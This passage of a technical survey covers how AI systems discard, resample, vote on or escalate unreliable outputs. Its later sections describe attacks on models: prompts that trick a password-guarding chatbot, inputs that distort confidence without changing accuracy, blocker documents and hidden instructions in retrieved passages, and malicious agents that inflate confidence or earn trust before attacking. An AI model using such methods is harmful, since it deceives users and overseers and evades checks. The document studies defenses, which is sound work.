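A system that discards an output can continue without it, draw a new one from the same model, or pass the question to another model or a person. Replacements usually improve accuracy, but they take extra calls. Plain voting also improves with extra calls, so a fair comparison gives both methods the same number of calls.

If a flag marks 18% of outputs, including replacements, and the system replaces each marked output, an accepted vote takes 1/0.82 = 1.22 calls on average. In a test that compares five accepted votes with five unfiltered votes, the filtered system therefore uses an average of 22% more calls.

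The earlier example of a model with 80% accuracy shows how much this matters. One flag marks 60% of the model's wrong outputs and another marks 30%, and both mark 20% of its right ones. The questions have two possible answers, errors are independent, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Method | Average calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain vote over five | 5 | 94.2% |
| Plain vote over seven | 7 | 96.7% |
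| 60% flag, five outputs, no replacement | 5 | 95.9% |
| 60% flag, seven outputs, no replacement | 7 | 98.1% |
| 60% flag, replacement until five pass | 6.9 | 98.8% |
| 30% flag, five outputs, no replacement | 5 | 92.0% |
| 30% flag, replacement until five pass | 6.4 | 95.7% |

The better flag is worth using whether or not discarded outputs are replaced, and most of its benefit remains if the system draws seven outputs and drops the flagged ones. The weaker flag appears to help when discarded outputs are replaced, but the gain comes from the extra calls. It reaches 95.7%, compared with 94.2% for a plain vote over five outputs, but uses 6.4 calls on average. A plain vote with the same average number of calls, using five outputs on some questions and seven on others, reaches 95.9%.

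Plain voting can also use fewer calls. In a simulation on his existing samples, Ding stopped drawing outputs once they reached a consensus, and needed 19.8 outputs per question instead of 50 for the same error rate. A flagging method should therefore also have to beat a plain vote that stops early.

### What a new sample can repair

Resampling the same model on the same question can repeat the mistake that led to the discard. Repeats are most likely where wrong answers concentrate, and Althoubi's collision index measures that concentration.

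Redrawing does help on some questions that plain voting would lose. If a flag marks a share $s$ of wrong outputs and $a$ of right ones, and the model is right with probability $p$ on a given question, right answers lead among the accepted outputs when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1-s}{1-a}$$

For the 60% flag, the right side is 0.5, so a large vote finds the right answer whenever $p$ is above one third, rather than one half. Below one third, more replacements make the wrong result more likely. This assumes that the flag works equally well on every question, which the evidence on confidence scores makes doubtful.

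Replacement is also possible when outputs are free text and there is no common answer to count. Watts and Sokol (2024), in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, had a chatbot guard a password against a prompt that often tricked it into revealing it. Several copies of a model checked each reply, and if enough of them disapproved, the chatbot wrote a new one. Let $b$ be the share of bad replies, and let $g_b$ and $g_r$ be the chances that a bad and a good reply pass. The share of bad replies among those the system sends is

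$$\frac{b\,g_b}{b\,g_b + (1-b)\,g_r}$$

The cost per reply sent is the cost of writing and checking one reply divided by the share of all replies that pass.

In the main test, six checkers voted on each reply and rejected it if four disapproved. The chatbot wrote 1,137 replies to get 1,000 accepted ones, of which 32 were bad. This 3.2% failure rate falls between the two estimates, 2.2% and 4.2%, that Watts and Sokol had made from 50 earlier replies, 11 of them bad. Of the 137 rejected replies, 136 were bad, so without the checks the chatbot would have failed on 14.8% of its replies. The checks therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of nearly five. One check cost 1.41 times as much as writing a reply, so each accepted reply cost nearly 11 times as much as an unchecked one.

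Bad replies passed the checks 19% of the time. If every bad reply had been equally easy to spot, only 8% would have passed, so some replies must have convinced most of the checkers. Watts and Sokol allow for this in the higher of their two estimates and still project a failure rate of one in a trillion at about 160 times the cost of an unchecked reply. That projection relies on a sample of 11 bad replies. If one reply in a thousand is bad and every checker misses it, adding checkers cannot bring the failure rate below about one in a thousand.

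### A million steps without an error

The best-known system that discards outputs and samples replacements is MAKER, Meyerson and colleagues' pipeline for the Towers of Hanoi. The 20-disk puzzle takes $2^{20}-1$, or 1,048,575, moves, and each call to GPT-4.1-mini handled one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position.

MAKER kept drawing outputs for a step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It replaced any output that failed the length and format checks described earlier. The format check also required the position returned with each move to contain each of the 20 disks exactly once. MAKER completed every step correctly.

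The mathematics follows from the log-odds rule. If each vote is right with probability $p$ and all wrong votes agree, which is the worst case, each vote of lead multiplies the odds of being right by $p/(1-p)$. An answer that wins by $k$ votes is then right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $k = 3$, about one step in 970,000 goes wrong, so a task of 1,048,575 steps has only a 34% chance of finishing without an error. Raising $p$ to 0.999, an improvement of less than one percentage point per output, reduces the error rate to about one step in a billion and raises the chance of finishing without an error to 99.9%.

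A wider lead has the same effect. At $p = 0.99$, a lead of four votes raises the chance of finishing to about 99%, so a designer has to compare the cost of flags with the cost of more votes. Meyerson and colleagues give the expected cost of the whole task as approximately

$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{v\,(2p-1)}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one call, $s$ is now the number of steps, $v$ is the share of outputs that pass the checks, and $p$ is the accuracy of those that pass. Each accepted vote adds $2p-1$ to the right answer's lead on average, so a lead of $k$ takes about $k/(2p-1)$ accepted votes.

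Without flags, a model with 99% accuracy needs a lead of four votes, which takes about 4.1 calls per step. If flags raised accuracy to 99.9%, a lead of three would be enough and would take about 3.0 accepted votes per step. The flags would then save calls as long as they discarded no more than 26% of outputs. This saving depends on the flags raising accuracy enough to reduce the required lead.

### What MAKER's flags contributed

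MAKER flagged and discarded long outputs, but these were so rare that removing them hardly changed average accuracy, and the required vote lead stayed at three. Outputs longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long output, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg, found three legal moves where there should have been one, and repeated the same reasoning until it reached the token limit.

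The visible gain from strict checks was fewer coinciding errors. Meyerson and colleagues let the model write up to 2,048 tokens for each of the first two votes on every step, then counted the steps on which both votes were wrong. They repeated the count with different length limits, and with either the strict format check or software that repaired faulty formats. If every step had been equally hard, they would have expected at most one or two steps with two wrong votes. With a high length limit there were many more, especially with the repair software, and the strict checks removed some of them.

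This comparison reuses outputs from a single run. Meyerson and colleagues report no full run without flags. Their formula suggests that such a run would probably have succeeded, since a lead of three was still enough for a 95% chance of finishing. But the formula treats all steps as equally hard, so it may not account for the steps where flags matter most.

The hardest step in the run, step 10,241, is evidence against the flags. It took 18 votes, far more than any other step. In two sample wrong outputs from that step, the model read a peg's disks in the wrong order and moved disk 13 onto a peg that had disk 2 on top. Both outputs were short and well formatted, so the flags let them through. A simple program that checks whether moves are legal would have rejected both.

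The way the vote counted these mistakes also happened to help the right answer. The two outputs proposed the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, one with disk 13 at the bottom of the stack and the other with it on top. MAKER required an exact match, so it counted them as different answers. If it had compared only the moves, both votes would have gone to the same wrong answer.

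The task suited this method well. The strategy was in the prompt, so the model only had to carry out instructions. Each step had one short right answer that software could compare exactly, and the researchers knew the solution, so they could measure accuracy in advance. Meyerson and colleagues also report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, using a version that splits up the problem by itself, but that test varied the number of votes, not the flags.

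*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares MAKER with a theory of networks whose agents either certify a claim correctly or leave it blank, like an erasure in coding theory. The paper describes the match as only structural, because MAKER relies on repeated random votes rather than certain proof. The theory also does not cover agents that are confidently wrong, which MAKER had to handle at step 10,241.

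### When to pass a question on

In a *cascade*, a cheap model answers the questions it is confident about and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Passing a question on makes sense when the second model is sufficiently more likely to be right. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* states that, if there are no costs, the first model should pass a question on when the second model's chance of being right exceeds the probability that the first gives to its own best answer.

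Costs fit in easily. Let the two models be right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ on a question, let a right answer be worth 1, and let a wrong one cost $c$, as in Chow's rule. Passing the question on is worthwhile when

$$(1+c)\,(p_2-p_1) > d$$

where $d$ is the cost of the second call. A cheap model that is 70% likely to be right should pass on a question that the other would get right 95% of the time. It should usually keep one on which its own chance is 30% and the other's is 31%, although it is much less confident there. Low confidence shows that a question is hard, but the rule depends on the difference between the models.

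*When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) builds a cascade on this principle. It groups questions by the small model's confidence, measures the large model's average advantage in each group, and sends the groups with the greatest advantage to the large model. Estimating this advantage is harder than estimating the risk of an error. *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026) found that models could predict whether they were likely to fail but struggled to predict which of several costlier ways of working together would be worth using.

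Some small models give no usable sign that an answer may be wrong. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), the token probabilities of three of four model families had almost no entropy whether the answer was right or wrong, so no threshold could separate the two. Disagreement between models can serve as the warning sign instead. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* reports that using it to decide when to call a stronger model closes much of the accuracy gap with that model, at a fraction of the cost of always calling it.

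A system can also avoid calls whose answers would make no difference. CauTion, which Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CauTion*, designed to work out which variables in a dataset affect which others, first takes a vote among three statistical algorithms. It consults a language model only about disputed pairs of variables. If the language model has a share $\alpha$ of the total weight, it can overturn the algorithms only when their margin, as a share of their own votes, is at most

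$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

When three equally trusted algorithms split two to one, the margin is 1/3. A language model can change that result only if the margin is below a limit set by the model's weight. With a weight of 0.3, the limit is 0.43, so the model can change the result. With a weight of 0.2, the limit is only 0.25, so CauTion does not call the model.

On a network of 76 variables, the algorithms agreed on 96.6% of the pairs and were right on 99.6% of those. Many of these were probably easy cases in which neither variable affects the other. But the algorithms were unanimously wrong on about 11 pairs, and CauTion never consulted the language model about them. CauTion also discards the language model's answers without replacing them. It asks about the direction of an effect twice, once with the variables in each order, and if the answers conflict, it ignores both and lets the algorithms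 decide. A third request would take little compute, but the answer would probably reflect the same sensitivity to wording.

### Cascades that can withhold an answer

The last model in a cascade cannot pass a question on, so it must answer or abstain. Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025), in *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, asked whether the cheaper models before it should also be able to abstain. They gave each model except the last two confidence thresholds. The model answers if its confidence is above the upper threshold, abstains if it is below the lower one, and otherwise passes the question on.

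Letting an earlier model abstain can save money because large models tend to fail on questions that are hard for small ones. Shared failures weaken a vote, but here they let a cheap model predict when an expensive one will fail. In one of the paper's examples, the last model withholds 30% of answers. An earlier model stops a fifth of those questions, or 6% of the total, plus another 1.5% that the last model would have answered. If the earlier model costs a tenth as much as the full cascade, total cost falls by 6.75%, and the share of withheld answers rises to 31.5%.

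Zellinger and colleagues tested pairs of models on six sets of questions and scored each cascade by a weighted sum of its errors, cost and withheld answers. Early withholding improved this score by 2.2% on average, ranging from 2% worse to 7.3% better across the six sets. It cut cost by 13.0% and errors by 5.0%, but the rate of withheld answers rose by 4.1%, so some of the drop in errors must come from answering fewer questions. Results for individual pairs varied much more; one pair improved by 24% on a summarization task, and another got 12% worse on GSM8K. The researchers set the thresholds using only about 300 questions, which may explain some of this variation.

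*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) added a guarantee. Its cascade judges which of two AI outputs people would prefer. It starts with the small model Mistral-7B, moves to GPT-3.5 and then GPT-4 when confidence is too low, and withholds a judgement if confidence is still too low with GPT-4. Each judge measures its confidence by using examples of several people's choices to predict the preference once for each person, then averaging the probabilities.

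The method starts with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it uses calibration questions to calculate a pessimistic estimate of how often the judge disagrees with people, and it stops before that estimate exceeds the target. The guarantee is stronger than the one from Gu and colleagues in two ways. It limits errors among the judgements given, not among all questions, so a judge cannot meet the target just by answering rarely. It also holds for at least 90% of calibration sets, rather than on average over them.

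The target was 85% agreement with people on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI systems. The table shows cost relative to calling GPT-4 once per question.

| System | Agreement | Coverage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one prediction | 77.8% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Cascade, one prediction per judge | 85.2% | 60.9% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4, five predictions | 78.5% | 100% | 5.00 |
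| Cascade, five predictions per judge | 85.8% | 63.2% | 2.85 |

Jung and colleagues report savings of up to 40% when they compare each cascade with GPT-4 using the same number of predictions. The five-prediction cascade costs nearly three times as much as a single GPT-4 call. Going from one prediction to five raises coverage by only 2.3 points and costs over four times as much, so the cheapest version looks like the best value. The reported costs cover only calls to OpenAI's models and therefore leave out Mistral-7B.

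The cascade still leaves more than a third of the questions unanswered. People could answer them, but they also disagree more on these questions. With a 90% target, an average of 81.5% of annotators sided with the majority on the questions the cascade withheld, compared with 90.2% on those it judged. A single human judge would therefore differ from the majority on almost a fifth of the withheld questions, so matching the majority reliably would take several people.

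### Routing to the wrong model

A cascade can also pick the right questions to pass on but send them to the wrong model. Ding tested this with the students' outputs from three OpenAI models, using agreement among a model's own outputs to choose the questions.

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always GPT-4.1-nano (smallest) | 30% |
| Always GPT-4.1-mini (middle) | 40% |
| Always GPT-4.1 (largest) | 33% |
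| Random routing, best setting | 34% |
| Routing by agreement, best setting | 36% |
| Perfect routing | 44% |

Routing by agreement beat both the smallest and the largest model, so agreement helped sort the questions. But it sent the difficult ones to GPT-4.1, which gave consistent answers without being more accurate. Using GPT-4.1-mini for every question would have been better, and even perfect routing would have beaten that by only four points.

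Ding labels these figures as GPQA results, but they are close to averages over GPQA and the AIME contest combined. In his other tables, GPT-4.1-mini scores about 52% on GPQA alone and GPT-4.1 scores 48%, so the order is the same but the gap is smaller. The result also depends on an unusual set of models, in which the most expensive one was not the best. A designer should therefore measure the second model's accuracy on the questions it will receive instead of inferring it from size or price.

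Liu reports more favourable results in *LLMs as a Jury* for a cascade that asks two models first and consults the full panel of four only if they disagree. The cascade matched the full panel's accuracy on every benchmark at close to the cost of two models, and beat repeated sampling from one model at the same average cost. The match with the full panel is partly to be expected, because once two of four members agree, the other two can tie with them but cannot outvote them. The cascade also accepts any mistake that the first two models share.

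*Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) ran Google's Gemini three times on questions about videos and passed a question to Anthropic's Claude whenever the three answers differed. This routing scored 82.0, compared with 80.2 for the best single Gemini run and 80.3 for a vote over five Gemini outputs and one from Claude. Accepting Claude's answer only when it agreed with Gemini's majority scored 79.8, because that rule discards Claude's answer in the cases where it might correct Gemini. The paper describes the difference between routing and the six-way vote as close to noise, so the evidence for routing is suggestive at best.

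### How errors and refusals build up

In a pipeline, an unflagged error becomes input to the next stage. Voting there may not reveal it, because all the outputs start from the same wrong input. If MAKER had accepted a wrong position at one step, every vote at the next step could have agreed on a move that followed correctly from that position. The outputs would have been independent and confident, and they would have passed the format check.

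*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) studied AI agents on tasks of 20 to 200 steps and found that after one wrong step, the next was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong. Some of that increase may come from hard tasks, where any step is more likely to fail. Recovery depended on feedback from outside the model. Agents that wrote software often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because the environment revealed them, whereas agents that operated a computer's screen noticed their mistakes but stayed stuck without that feedback.

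Errors that stop a pipeline can be less harmful than errors that let it finish. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes both in agents that set up physics simulations. In one task, all five runs contained mistakes that would have produced plausible but wrong results. In another, two runs contained mistakes that would have crashed the simulation, so the agent could see and correct them.

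A pipeline can avoid passing on errors by stopping whenever a stage is unsure, but refusals build up. If ten stages each pass 95% of their inputs, only 60% of questions reach the end. What happens after a flag therefore matters much more than for a single question. Suppose each of ten stages is right 95% of the time, any error spoils the final answer, and a flag marks 80% of wrong outputs and 2% of right ones.

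| Response to a flagged output | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Accuracy over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the flag | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Withhold | 54% | 90% | 49% |
| Draw a new output | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Replace it with a right answer every time | 100% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Withholding flagged outputs without a fallback loses right answers. Drawing a new output instead adds only about 6% to the number of calls and raises accuracy from 60% to 90%. A perfect replacement would hardly do better, because the remaining errors are the ones the flag missed. An expensive expert would therefore add little for the money here, and a better flag would help much more.

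This depends on new outputs being as accurate as the first ones. If a stage fails because its input is hard or already wrong, drawing again will produce more failures, and the pipeline needs another source of answers. Asking the same model to correct itself is not dependable. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5, which was 66% accurate, corrected 26.8% of its own errors, while a model that was 94% accurate corrected only 16.7%. The stronger model's errors were probably harder. How often a model detected its errors did not predict how often it corrected them.

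*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system of agents that search for mathematical proofs. Each proof needed every checker's approval, and a check that broke down counted as a rejection, so one faulty checker could block a correct proof. With five checkers that each break down 5% of the time, a correct proof would pass only 77% of the time, even if the checkers never misjudged it. False flags can also spread through a system, as errors do. The paper found that mistaken criticism from the system's verifier could contaminate the memory used in later attempts.

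### Tests at equal cost

Repeating MAKER's full run without flags would take more than three million calls and reveal little, because both versions would probably finish. A better experiment would take the steps where several early votes were wrong, draw a few hundred outputs for each, and count the right answers and the most common wrong answer with and without the flags. The flags would be worth having if they changed which answer got the most votes, or if they reduced the total number of calls, including discarded ones, needed to reach a three-vote lead. Repeating the test on a task with less uniform steps, such as writing software, would show whether the result depends on the puzzle.

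Researchers should compare a cascade with every model it contains, including the middle ones, and with a plain vote at the same total cost. They would have to choose the thresholds on questions not used in the comparison. If routing changed the result on 10% of questions and raised accuracy by two points, detecting the gain would take about 2,000 questions. They should also record how accurate the second model is on the questions it receives, since Ding's cascade failed there even though its flag carried some information.

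## Whether flags hold up under attack and on unfamiliar inputs

A flag that catches 90% of a model's ordinary mistakes may catch far fewer of the mistakes an attacker designs to evade it. The attacker can try many versions of an input and use one that produces a wrong answer without a flag. If each version had an independent 10% chance of evading the flag, 20 attempts would give the attacker an 88% chance of finding at least one that did.

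Attackers can use a model's confidence to speed up their search for inputs that fool it. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) showed that an attacker who sees only a model's replies can ask how confident it is and use the answer to guide the next change to the input. Other attacks target the confidence score itself. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that they can seriously distort the confidence that models state. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) uses a language model to write prompts meant to make another model confident when it is wrong and unsure when it is right. The prompts are also meant to leave that model's accuracy unchanged, so a designer who monitored only accuracy would not notice a successful attack.

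An attack can do harm without reversing the scores. For the 80%-accurate model in the earlier examples, an attack that cuts the flag's detection rate from 60% to 30% makes discarding a flagged pair worse than keeping it.

### Forced flags and forced refusals

An attacker can also cause correct outputs to be flagged. Suppose six of nine outputs are correct and the other three share a wrong answer. Plain voting ignores the flags, so the correct answer still wins. If the system discards flagged outputs, three false flags produce a tie and four make the wrong answer win. If it counts each flagged output as half a vote, the attacker must get all six correct outputs flagged even to produce a tie. But if the system answers only when at least six unflagged outputs agree, one false flag stops it from answering.

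Researchers have shown several ways to force refusals. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes attacks that block legitimate requests by making a safety filter mistake them for harmful ones. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) reports an attack on *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system looks up documents and gives them to a model along with the question. A single "blocker" document in the database could make the system refuse a chosen question.

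A system's operator may also abuse abstention. In experiments on credit data, *Confidential Guardian* (2025) made a model artificially uncertain about chosen loan requests, such as those above $20,000. A lender could use this to turn away certain applicants while appearing cautious. Selective accuracy would not reveal any of these attacks, because it counts only the answers a system gives.

### How much the option to abstain can add

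Adversarial examples are inputs with small changes that cause a classifier to make a mistake. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the difference in difficulty between detecting these inputs and classifying them correctly is smaller than it seems.

Let $x$ be an original input and $\hat x$ the attacker's version of it. A classifier is robust on $x$ up to distance $\varepsilon$ if it correctly labels every $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. A detector is a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust on $x$ up to distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Requiring a correct label on $x$ rules out a detector that rejects everything.

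Tramèr turns any detector that is robust up to $\varepsilon$ into a classifier that is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier runs the detector on an input $\hat x$ and returns the detector's label if there is one. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that input.

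The search always succeeds, because the original $x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input $x'$ first, but its distance from the original is at most

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

Within that distance, every label that the detector gives is right, so the label of $x'$ is right too.

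Conversely, a similar argument turns a classifier that is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ into a detector that is robust up to $\varepsilon$. The detector rejects any input within $\varepsilon/2$ of another that the classifier labels differently. Suppose it accepted an $\hat x$ with a wrong label, at distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$. The point halfway between them would need both the wrong label, because it is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, and the right label, because it is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, which is impossible. However, the detector may reject more ordinary inputs than the classifier gets wrong, because it also rejects correctly labelled inputs that lie close to a differently labelled one.

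Abstention can therefore at most double the size of the changes that a system tolerates at a given accuracy: if the best possible classifier reaches that accuracy only against changes up to size $r$, no detector can reach it against changes larger than $2r$. Coding theory has the same factor of two between erasures and errors, and between detecting errors and correcting them. For example, a code with a minimum distance of five can detect any four errors but correct only two. Tramèr's search for a nearby accepted input corresponds to a decoder's search for the nearest codeword.

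The theorem does not rule out a fast robust detector where no fast robust classifier exists. The classifier it constructs would usually be too slow to run, since it may have to search an enormous number of inputs. For a 100-word prompt, replacing any two words with any of 10,000 others gives about half a trillion versions. Tramèr argues that a fast robust detector should still surprise researchers, because the construction needs no extra training data, and a shortage of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power.

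This makes the theorem a useful check on published claims. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, one detector reportedly achieved 75% accuracy against changes of size 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, but the best known classifier reached 30% at that size. Of the 14 published detectors that Tramèr examined, 12 implied a classifier far better than any known, mainly because most of their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks, not against an attacker who adapts to the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already shown how to bypass ten detection methods.

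Defences with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. A classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value implies that a detector can achieve 39% against changes of up to 8/255. The best practical detector reached 37%.

Attackers of language models often do not have to keep their changes small. They may be able to add a whole document or control one member of an ensemble. A limit on the size of a change is of little use against such attacks, but a limit on the number of votes an attacker controls can help.

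### Votes that an attacker cannot overturn

Suppose the leading answer has $A$ votes, the runner-up has $B$, and an attacker can change $m$ votes. In the worst case, every changed vote moves from the leader to the runner-up. The leader still wins if

$$A - m > B + m, \quad\text{that is,}\quad A - B > 2m$$

If the attacker can only remove votes, for example by forcing flags, a leader with $A$ votes stays ahead of a runner-up with $B$ after losing $m$ votes if $A - m > B$, so a lead of more than $m$ is safe. A lead of 30 to 15 survives seven switched votes (23 to 22) or fourteen removed ones (16 to 15). This holds however clever the attack is, because the result depends only on how many votes the attacker can change, not on the content of the attacker's outputs.

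A system has only the votes left after an attack, but the condition also applies to them. If the observed lead exceeds $2m$, switching $m$ votes cannot have changed the winner. A system could withhold its answer whenever the observed lead is $2m$ or less, but this makes it easier for an attacker to force refusals. Switching $m$ votes can shrink the lead by up to $2m$, so the original lead must exceed $4m$ to guarantee an answer. With 15 outputs and $m=2$, an attacker can turn an 11–4 lead for the right answer into a 9–6 lead, and the system withholds the answer even though it still wins. A 12–3 lead falls only to 10–5, so the system still answers.

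The hard part is ensuring that an attacker controls only $m$ votes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this for attacks on training data. It divides the training examples into separate parts, trains one classifier on each, and takes a vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only that example's content, so adding or removing an example affects one classifier and therefore at most one vote.

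On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the method guaranteed the result for at least half of the test images even if an attacker added or removed more than 500 training images. On CIFAR-10, which is harder, the same guarantee covered only nine. For an answer to stay the same after 500 votes switch, it must lead by more than 1,000 votes. That requires more than 1,000 classifiers, each trained on fewer than 60 of the 60,000 MNIST images. This is feasible for digits but much less so for tasks that need more data.

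*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to retrieved documents. An ordinary RAG system gives the model all the passages together, so one malicious passage can determine the answer. The paper's system, RobustRAG, asks the model to answer from each passage separately, or to say "I don't know" if the passage is irrelevant. It discards the "I don't know" outputs and combines the rest, using a plain vote for multiple-choice questions. If the leading answer among the honest outputs is ahead by more than $m$ votes, $m$ malicious passages cannot change the result. The threshold is $m$ rather than $2m$ because the lead is counted without the attacker's votes.

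Processing each passage separately also protects the flags. A malicious passage can make the model output "I don't know" for that passage but cannot affect its outputs for the others, so a blocker document could remove only one vote.

Short free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" should count as the same answer. RobustRAG extracts keywords from each output, keeps those that appear in enough outputs, and asks the model to answer using only those keywords. The table gives results for the small model Mistral-7B with ten passages, one of them malicious. The attack in the last two columns hides instructions in the malicious passage.

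| Questions | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, guaranteed | RobustRAG, under attack | Ordinary RAG, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | 71% | 38% | 72% | 5% |
| Natural Questions | 61% | 26% | 62% | 8% |

The guarantee covers every possible attack that uses one malicious passage, so the worst-case accuracy for RealtimeQA is between 38% and 72%. On multiple-choice questions from the same source, where simple counting is possible, RobustRAG's accuracy was 81% without an attack, and its guaranteed accuracy was 71%. Across the tasks measured, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. The guarantee drops to zero when five of the ten passages are malicious.

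Discarding the "I don't know" outputs can allow a single malicious passage to introduce a keyword by itself. With Xiang and colleagues' settings, a keyword must appear in at least a fifth of the remaining outputs, though never more than three are required. It therefore needs to appear in two outputs if ten remain, but in only one if five remain.

Counting votes offers much less protection when every output depends on the same tampered input. In an ensemble that uses repeated sampling, malicious text in the question reaches every sample, so the attacker may control all the votes. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that changes to a shared input don't alter a majority vote if most members agree on the answer and each of them keeps it after the changes. That condition may be hard to meet, because a change that misleads one model may well mislead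 others.

### Groups of agents with a dishonest member

When votes are weighted by confidence, a dishonest agent can easily gain influence by overstating its confidence. Suppose four honest agents give the right answer with a confidence of 0.6 each, and three malicious ones give the same wrong answer with a confidence of 1.0. The right answer wins a plain vote by four to three but loses a weighted one by 3.0 to 2.4. To win the weighted vote, the four honest agents would need an average confidence above 0.75.

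Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported much more encouraging results in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*. In their method, CP-WBFT, agents first adopt answers from more confident neighbours. The answer with the highest average confidence then wins, and ties go to the answer with more agents behind it. One version got every question right with six of the seven agents faulty.

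But the faulty agents in this test were weaker models that answered as well as they could and did not deliberately misstate their confidence. Each task also had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues had chosen because strong models usually got them right and weak ones did not. The test shows that confidence can pick out one right answer among six honest mistakes, but not that the method works against malicious agents.

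Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested the same method with agents that gave a weak model's answers and always reported a confidence of 1.0. With one such agent among seven, and every agent connected to every other, the accuracy of the four strongest honest agents on 30 commonsense questions fell from 85% to 17%. On the HMMT mathematics contest, four honest agents running GPT-5.6-sol answered every problem correctly before they communicated, but only 10% correctly after communicating in a group with three malicious agents.

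Lee and colleagues propose that each agent score the answers it receives instead of trusting the sender's confidence. The agent then drops some of the answers that score below its own and uses the rest to revise its answer. On HMMT, this kept the honest agents' accuracy at 93%. A plain vote on the first answers would have been more accurate, because four right answers out of seven always win. It would also have taken only seven model calls per problem, compared with 91 for six rounds of scoring and revising.

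The scoring method was more useful with weaker agents. On MATH-500, where single strong agents were right about 68% of the time, the group's majority reached 72% to 74% despite one malicious member. The only attack in these tests used a weak model's answers. Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who writes wrong answers that other agents would score highly. Tramèr found the same gap in the tests of most detectors.

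Weights based on past performance have a different weakness. *MiniRep* (2026) points out that a malicious agent can behave honestly until it has a good reputation and then attack. Under log-odds weighting, an agent that has been right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, enough to outvote two honest agents that have each been right 80% of the time, whose weights total 2.77. Karge's gate would also let this agent vote, because it admits agents based on their records.

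Discussion between agents can also let one bad output influence several votes. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one agent received false information and passed it on in good faith. In that setup, debate was never significantly better than a plain vote among agents given the same information, and on an ethics task it was worse for all three models. The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other dissenter, but it dissented more often. Debate did better than a plain vote only when most agents had received false information.

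*MADBench* (2026) found that honest agents rarely gave in to deliberate attackers. At most 3.26% of those that began with the right answer changed to a wrong one. When three of five agents gave the same wrong answer, the attack succeeded 28% of the time, whereas it would have succeeded every time under a plain vote. The paper notes that more carefully prepared arguments might persuade more agents.

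Plain voting fails when most of the agents are corrupted. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) compared it with a method that interleaves the agents' writing instead of only counting their final answers. The two methods were equally accurate on average when one or two of five agents were corrupted, but interleaving was 25 percentage points more accurate when three or four were. In one test with Llama-3.3-70B and three corrupted agents, plain voting was right 0.8% of the time and interleaving 89%.

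*RoPoLL* (2026) explains why no method can guarantee such a recovery. If at least half of a panel's members can produce arbitrary outputs, they can imitate an honest panel with a different answer, and the outputs don't show which members are honest. The corrupted agents in *The Consensus Trap* were presumably more limited in what they could output. Designers also may not know how many corrupted members to guard against. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that classical guarantees assume a fixed, known number of faulty units, whereas an attack on a network of agents can spread while the network is running.

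### Thresholds on unfamiliar questions

Flags can also fail without an attacker, because a threshold that suits one set of questions may not suit another. In the earlier five-output example, the four-vote rule passed 78% of right answers and 12% of wrong ones, and 0.9% of the answers it gave were wrong. If new questions are harder and the vote is right on 70% of them, this error rate rises to 6.2%, even if the rule still passes the same shares of right and wrong answers. If it also starts to pass 40% of wrong answers, the error rate rises to 18%. A stricter threshold can correct for harder questions, but a flag that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones may need replacing.

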